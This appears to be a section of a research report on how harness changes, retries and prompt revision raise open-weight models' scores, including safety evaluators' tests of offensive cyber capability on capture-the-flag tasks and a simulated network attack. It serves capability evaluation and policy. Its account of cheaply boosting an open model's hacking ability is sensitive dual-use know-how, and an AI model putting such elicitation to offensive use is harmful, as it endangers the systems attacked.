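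On maths problems, the gap can be very large. When Brown and colleagues increased the number of attempts by Llama-3-8B-Instruct from 100 to 10,000, coverage rose from 82.9% to 98.4%. When they selected answers by majority vote or with a model trained to score them, the largest improvement over the same range was from 40.5% to 41.4%. A majority vote can't select a correct answer that appears only rarely. Adding more AI judges doesn't necessarily help either, because they tend to make the same mistakes. In data that Iyengar analysed, a third of the wrong answers to a set of maths problems were marked correct by at least six of eight AI judges.

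Software tests are better checkers, but they miss some bugs. In *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024) let models retry short programming problems until their code passed the standard tests, then ran that code through a much larger set of tests. Among the programs that passed the standard tests, those from weaker models failed the larger set more often. Some models could not have matched a single attempt by GPT-4o even with unlimited retries. If a hidden bug does more harm than a working program does good, it may be best to stop after a few attempts.

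Retries help most when results are easy to check reliably. A proof checker accepts only valid proofs, and a timer shows which version of a program is fastest. For these tasks, pass@k is close to the success rate a user can get in practice. For a bug fix without good tests, pass@1 or the score after selection is a more realistic estimate.

### Whether old coverage limits new harnesses

If a new harness could only make existing successes more frequent, pass@k in the old harness would be a ceiling on single-attempt scores in every later one. Several results fit this idea. On all three text benchmarks, gpt-oss-20b's pass@1 in the optimised harness stayed below its pass@64 in the base harness. The pattern is similar for the coding models in the study by Yao, Zeng and colleagues. Nemotron 3 Ultra scores 73.9% in a single attempt in OpenCode, according to *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning*, and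 Gupta and colleagues obtained 76.2% for Qwen3.6-27B in the AWS harness. Both scores are well above the model's average for a single attempt in mini-swe-agent, but just below the share of tasks it solved at least once in eight attempts there. The better harnesses may simply have made occasional successes reliable, although similar totals don't prove that the models solved the same tasks.

Coverage also did not grow when Wang and colleagues ran their automated search on Terminal-Bench 2.1. Five attempts in the original harness solved 82.0% of tasks at least once, while one attempt in each of five successive harnesses solved 79.0%. When the model could see its previous attempt and the test result before trying again, it solved 87.1%. Single-attempt comparisons can't show whether a harness makes success more reliable or makes more tasks solvable. Dan and colleagues reported that Inkling solved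 between 21 and 32 hard tasks depending on the harness, which could reflect either kind of gain.

The clearest evidence against a ceiling comes from longer tasks. In *Test-Time Compute Scales Better with Parallel Agent Teams*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) gave frozen copies of the open-weight Qwen3.8-27B 12 hours for each of 12 tasks, from speeding up graphics-chip code to formal mathematics. An automatic scorer graded every submission. The 100 agents either worked alone or formed ten teams of ten and could share notes on a forum. The forum is a harness change because the weights, the time and the number of agents stay the same.

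The best team beat the best lone agent on 10 of the 12 tasks. On one formal mathematics task, the best of 100 lone agents scored 19.0 out of 100 on average, and the best of ten teams scored 54.8. Even a single team of ten agents averaged 23.2. More lone attempts would not have closed the gap quickly. If scores are normally distributed with mean μ and standard deviation σ, the expected best of N attempts is roughly μ + σ√(2 ln N), so going from 10 to 100 attempts adds less than one standard deviation. By comparison, teams averaged 2.3 standard deviations above lone agents on a machine-learning task. However, on the four tasks where the researchers tried a single team of 100, it scored below ten teams of ten.

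A ceiling based on pass@k also depends on k. As Brown and colleagues point out, a model that gives every possible text some probability would eventually solve everything. That is useful only if the cost is affordable. In their tests, Gemma-2B solved 0.02% of competitive programming problems in one attempt and 7.1% within 10,000 attempts, while the Pythia models, which had seen less code in training, solved none within 10,000.

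Zero successes in 128 attempts do not prove that an agent cannot solve a task. An agent that solves a task 1% of the time has a 28% chance (0.99¹²⁸) of failing all 128 attempts. After 128 failures, the 95% upper confidence limit on the success rate is 1 − 0.05^(1/128), or about 2.3%. For the George Litto question, the optimised harness therefore raised the success rate from at most about 2% to 95%. The base harness might have found the article eventually, but the optimised harness made the question solvable in practice.

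Benchmarks often contain many tasks with such tiny success rates. *More Bang for the Buck* (Meir, Keidar and colleagues, 2026) shows that the unsolved share, 1 − pass@k, then shrinks in proportion to k^(−α) once k is large. Brown and colleagues' figures for SWE-bench Lite, 84.1% unsolved after one attempt and 44% after 250, imply that α is about 0.12. At that rate, each doubling of attempts would leave about 92% of the unsolved tasks unsolved. A harness that makes rare successes common can therefore raise the score as much as a very large number of retries would, even if it solves no task that was impossible with the old harness.

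## What safety evaluators found when they improved an open model's harness

Safety evaluators test new models to find out whether they could help someone do serious harm. Nobody can recall an open model's weights after release, so evaluators testing one at release also have to allow for harnesses that don't exist yet. The available measurements range from a large gain on security puzzles to no detectable gain on long software tasks, and few of them compare harnesses on an open model.

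### Measuring gains in training compute

Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, made the first systematic estimate of how much a finished model can still improve. They reviewed techniques from better prompts to fine-tuning, which researchers had tested on many different benchmarks. To compare them, they converted each improvement into a compute-equivalent gain. Let P(C) be the score of a model trained with an amount of computing C, and P\*(C) its score with the technique added. Then find the amount C′ for which

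P(C′) = P\*(C)

The compute-equivalent gain is C′/C. A gain of 5 means the technique helps as much on that benchmark as training the model with five times the compute.

Many of the techniques they reviewed change the weights. The table shows those that don't.

| Technique | Benchmark | Compute-equivalent gain | Computing per answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solved examples in the prompt | SuperGLUE, language tasks | more than 26 | 5 to 50 times |
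| Prompting for step-by-step reasoning | several | more than 9 | about 10 times |
| LATS, a tree-searching agent | HumanEval, short programs | more than 10 | about 80 times |
| Tree of Thoughts, a search over partial solutions | puzzles | not measurable | about 100 times |
| 1,000 times as many attempts | programming contests | more than 100 | 1,000 times |

LATS is the closest to a modern harness. It lets the model try several actions, test its code, reflect on failures and return to the most promising branch. OpenAI's GPT-3.5 with LATS outscored GPT-4 with a simple prompt. GPT-4 probably took about ten times as much compute to train, so LATS was probably equivalent to more than a tenfold increase in training compute. On questions that require several Wikipedia articles, LATS scored 39 points above a simpler agent. Ten times the training compute had added 15 points, so Davidson and colleagues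 extrapolated that LATS was equivalent to 10^(39/15), or about 400, times the compute. They call this figure very uncertain because they estimated the effect of compute from only two models.

The other figures are also rough, because Davidson and colleagues ran no experiments and researchers who publish a technique tend to pick benchmarks on which it does well. The measure is also undefined for many agent tasks. A model without tools can't run code or browse the web however long it is trained, so no C′ exists.

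Later studies use a stronger baseline, which makes the gains look smaller. In 2023, studies usually compared an agent with a bare model, but people now run open models in harnesses that already have tools and a working control loop. Liu and Han found that established coding harnesses mostly score within 5 points of each other, which suggests that a further tenfold gain is unlikely for a model that already has a good harness. Davidson and colleagues also found smaller gains from step-by-step reasoning when they used data from newer models.

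The evaluators expected diminishing returns from combining techniques, and there is weak evidence for this. In the automated search by Lin, Liu and colleagues, the separate effects of the new harness's parts add up to 8.8 points on Terminal-Bench, but the complete harness gained 7.3. The evaluators also expected that larger models would often benefit more, but the evidence for this is mixed. Context management in a small window helped stronger models most, while weaker models' scores usually varied more between complete harnesses.

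Gundlach, Brown and colleagues followed up the 2023 estimate with data on 18 models from the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, which records accuracy and cost. In the most extreme cases, a harness built for a particular benchmark matched the accuracy of a general one at about a hundredth of the cost. On a set of scientific programming tasks, a harness that had models debug their own code lowered their cost and raised their accuracy. On GAIA's research questions, switching harnesses helped some models and hurt others.

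After accounting for price and benchmark, Gundlach and colleagues found that harnesses explained more of the variation in scores than models did. The leaderboard mostly compares one general harness with specialised ones, which may be overfitted to their benchmarks, so we should expect larger harness effects there. On SWE-Bench Pro, Dan and colleagues found that models explained more of the variation than harnesses did.

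### Security puzzles for less than $36

*Dynamic Risk Assessments for Offensive Cybersecurity Agents* (Wei, Stroebl and colleagues, 2025) reports the most direct test of what a user could add to an open model. The team, led by Princeton researchers, used Alibaba's Qwen2.5-32B-Coder-Instruct on capture-the-flag tasks, which are security puzzles where the solver has to find a hidden string. The main tasks came from a competition for high-school students, and the team used 54 for development and 36 for testing. They allowed eight hours on one H100 graphics chip, or the equivalent, which cost less than $36.

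They tried five ways to improve the agent, without help from a stronger model or a human expert:

| Method | Model weights | When the computing is used |
|---|---|---|
| More attempts at each task | unchanged | during the task |
| More steps in each attempt | unchanged | during the task |
| A prompt revised after each failure | unchanged | during the task |
| A search for a better workflow | unchanged | beforehand |
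| Training on the model's own successes | changed | beforehand |

In its original harness, the agent solved 58% of the test tasks in a single attempt. Revising the prompt, the best method within the budget, raised this by more than 40% in relative terms, to at least 81%. This method leaves the weights unchanged and has the same model read the log after a failed attempt and write additional guidance for the next one.

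Part of the increase comes from retrying. The 58% is a pass@1 score, while the improved figure counts a task as solved if any of the successive attempts works. But revising the prompt solved more tasks than the same number of plain retries, so the guidance itself helped. A user could benefit from the extra attempts too, because it is clear when an answer to one of these puzzles is right. The advantage mostly disappears when a failed attempt has lasting consequences and the agent can't start again.

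The workflow search also raised the single-attempt score, but its results were noisy. Wei and colleagues ran each candidate workflow five times and reported the best average, which makes the gain look somewhat larger than it was. Training the model on 33 successful runs also improved its performance on the test tasks. Longer training made its answers less varied, which reduced the benefit of repeated attempts.

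On two other sets of security tasks, giving the agent more attempts and more steps also raised scores, with diminishing returns. The agent sometimes repeated the same command without making progress. Long runs also filled the context window because the harness didn't shorten the history, so better context management, like Lewis's, might have raised the scores further. But 36 school-level puzzles can't show how much an agent would gain on realistic security work.

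### Open models in government tests

Government evaluators have tested much stronger open models, usually in one harness each. The UK AI Security Institute's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* covers GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro. The institute gave the models five attempts at each of 70 short security tasks, with 2.5 million tokens per attempt. GLM-5.2 performed about as well as the best closed models released four months earlier, and DeepSeek V4-Pro matched a closed model released five months before it.

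AISI says these results probably underestimate the open models slightly, because it did not tune its setup for them. When it raised the budget to 50 million tokens per task and ran the full set of 96 tasks, the open models still matched the same closed ones. The gap seems stable, but the larger budget may have raised every model's score. Readers can't check this because AISI did not publish the open models' scores at both limits.

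AISI also tested the models on a simulated company network with a 32-step attack path. GLM-5.2 kept pace with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 up to step 11 and then stalled. AISI couldn't tell whether it lacked the security skills for the next step or the ability to stay on track during a long task. The cause matters for predicting later gains, because a harness can more easily help an agent keep track of a long task than supply missing expertise.

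The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) evaluated DeepSeek V4 Pro in a simple harness that alternates between actions and results. It used the same kind of harness and fixed token budgets for the models it compared. V4 Pro scored 74% on SWE-bench Verified. CAISI notes that its scores on this benchmark tend to be lower than other evaluators', probably because of differences in prompts, harnesses and budgets.

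UK AISI and CAISI tested Kimi K3 together and reported the results in *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). They published it on 23 July, a week after the model became available and four days before the deadline its developer, Moonshot AI, had set for releasing the weights. Kimi K3 reached step 17 of the simulated attack on average and completed it in one of ten runs, with a limit of 100 million tokens per run. The institutes ran only some of their tests because of how Moonshot hosted the model. A thorough search for the best harness would have been difficult in so little time.

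Epoch AI, which reported the 15-point spread for Kimi K2 Thinking, also reports that switching harnesses changed the score of OpenAI's GPT-5 on SWE-bench Verified by up to 11 points. It cites a report by the open-model developer MiniMax that a score on tau-bench, a customer-service benchmark, was 23 points higher when the model was accessed through MiniMax's own interface instead of the standard one. An evaluator who used the standard interface could have blamed the model or the harness for the lower score.

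### Larger budgets and specialised harnesses

Extra computing helps with some kinds of work but not others. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* describes tests with Irregular, a security company, in which agents had much larger budgets than usual. AISI allowed 50 million tokens per attempt and used compaction. Agents solved about 8% of AISI's tasks only after the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens. Each doubling of the budget raised success rates by roughly the same number of percentage points, and newer models made better use of the extra tokens.

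AISI doesn't say whether these frontier models were open or closed, and it couldn't separate the harness's contribution from the model's. An open model might gain less if it loses track of long tasks. Cost is unlikely to stop anyone from trying, since AISI's runs averaged about $10 and all cost less than $60.

METR's *Measuring time horizon using Claude Code and Codex* (2026) found no clear gain from specialised harnesses. METR, an independent evaluation group, estimates the length of task a model can complete 50% of the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. It usually runs models in one of two general harnesses. ReAct is a simple loop, while Triframe has copies of the model propose several actions and rate them before it carries one out. Many people suspected that harnesses built for particular models would do much better.

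METR tested Claude Opus 4.5 in Claude Code and GPT-5 in Codex, then resampled the results to see how often each specialised harness came out ahead. Claude Code beat ReAct in 50.7% of the samples, about what chance would produce. Codex beat Triframe in only 14.5%, though the difference wasn't statistically significant. Raising the token limit for Opus 4.5 in Claude Code from 8 million to 32 million barely changed the estimate.

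The logs show some possible reasons. GPT-5 in Codex sometimes ended by offering further help to a user who wasn't there, and Opus 4.5 in Claude Code sometimes stuck to a poor plan until the last step. Developers mostly build these harnesses for people who check in and correct the agent, while METR's agents work alone. METR says small prompt changes might have helped moderately.

The result shows that a popular, heavily developed harness isn't always better than the simple one an evaluator already uses. It doesn't rule out large gains for an open model in an unsuitable harness, like those from repairing gpt-oss's tools, because both models are closed and both general harnesses already worked well.

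### What the rules ask for

The European Commission's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice is a voluntary way for developers to comply with the EU's AI Act. Its *Safety & Security Chapter* covers the most advanced models and treats harnesses as part of the risk. It says developers should consider, as far as they can reasonably foresee, the other software someone may integrate a model into and the computing power available when it runs.

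Elicitation means getting a model to show the abilities it already has. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) requires developers to use elicitation methods that are at least state of the art. The methods should match both the model's expected use and the capabilities of people who might misuse it. Examples include fine-tuning the model and changing its harness, tools, prompts and computing budget. This standard is demanding for an open model because its potential users include skilled teams with plenty of computing power.

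The Code also asks developers to assess a model fully before release and to run lighter tests throughout its life at chosen trigger points, which can depend on time or on the computing available to the model. For an open model, defenders can at least learn from these tests that a new harness has made old weights more capable. Monitoring is harder because people can run the weights privately.

METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025) shows how a hypothetical developer might put the Code into practice. A later version (METR, 2025) calls for state-of-the-art elicitation and "appropriate safety margins". Deciding how large those margins should be is the difficult part.

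### A safety margin at release

Davidson and colleagues argue that evaluators should treat a measured capability as a lower bound, since later techniques may raise it. Developers would then introduce protections before a model reaches the level considered dangerous. Anthropic's 2023 policy, for example, counted a task as passed if the model succeeded 10% of the time, and a capability threshold as met if the model passed half the tasks. A rule like this allows for harnesses that make occasional successes reliable, if evaluators run enough attempts to see those successes.

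Davidson and colleagues think a developer needs a smaller margin if it can monitor how people use the model and block dangerous uses. The case for a margin is therefore stronger for open models, whose developers can do neither. The low cost of the improvements in the Princeton study also strengthens that case.

The objection is that nobody knows how large the margin should be. Harness-only gains range from nothing to more than 40 points, depending on the model, the task and the starting harness, so a uniform 10-point margin would be too large for some models and far too small for others. Compute isn't a better unit. A margin based on the LATS figure would restrict a model whenever one trained with ten times the compute would be dangerous. This could block many harmless releases based on one result with GPT-3.5 on short programming problems. An excessive margin would also reduce the benefits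 of open models, including private use and independent safety research.

A margin may also matter less once a better open model is available. Kimi K3 came out a month after GLM-5.2 and got six steps further in the simulated attack, so a user who wanted a more capable agent could have switched to it instead of improving GLM-5.2's harness. But this is not a reason to release the strongest open model without a margin, because users have no better open model to switch to.

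Better testing can make the margin less arbitrary. To find a model's maximum capability, Gundlach and colleagues recommend running it in several harnesses and taking the best score. Wei and colleagues suggest raising the number of attempts and steps until the score stops improving. AISI also thinks elicitation experiments could help forecast future capabilities. At about $10 a run, five attempts at each of AISI's 96 short tasks would cost roughly $4,800 per harness, which a developer that can train a frontier model can afford.

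The margin would then need to cover only improvements that evaluators couldn't produce at release. Estimating those improvements requires a record of how scores rise over time, but Gundlach and colleagues found too little data to say how much harnesses have improved or how much more they could improve. Developers could start building that record by retesting the same open weights in current harnesses every six months, which would also fit the Code's provision for tests at set times.
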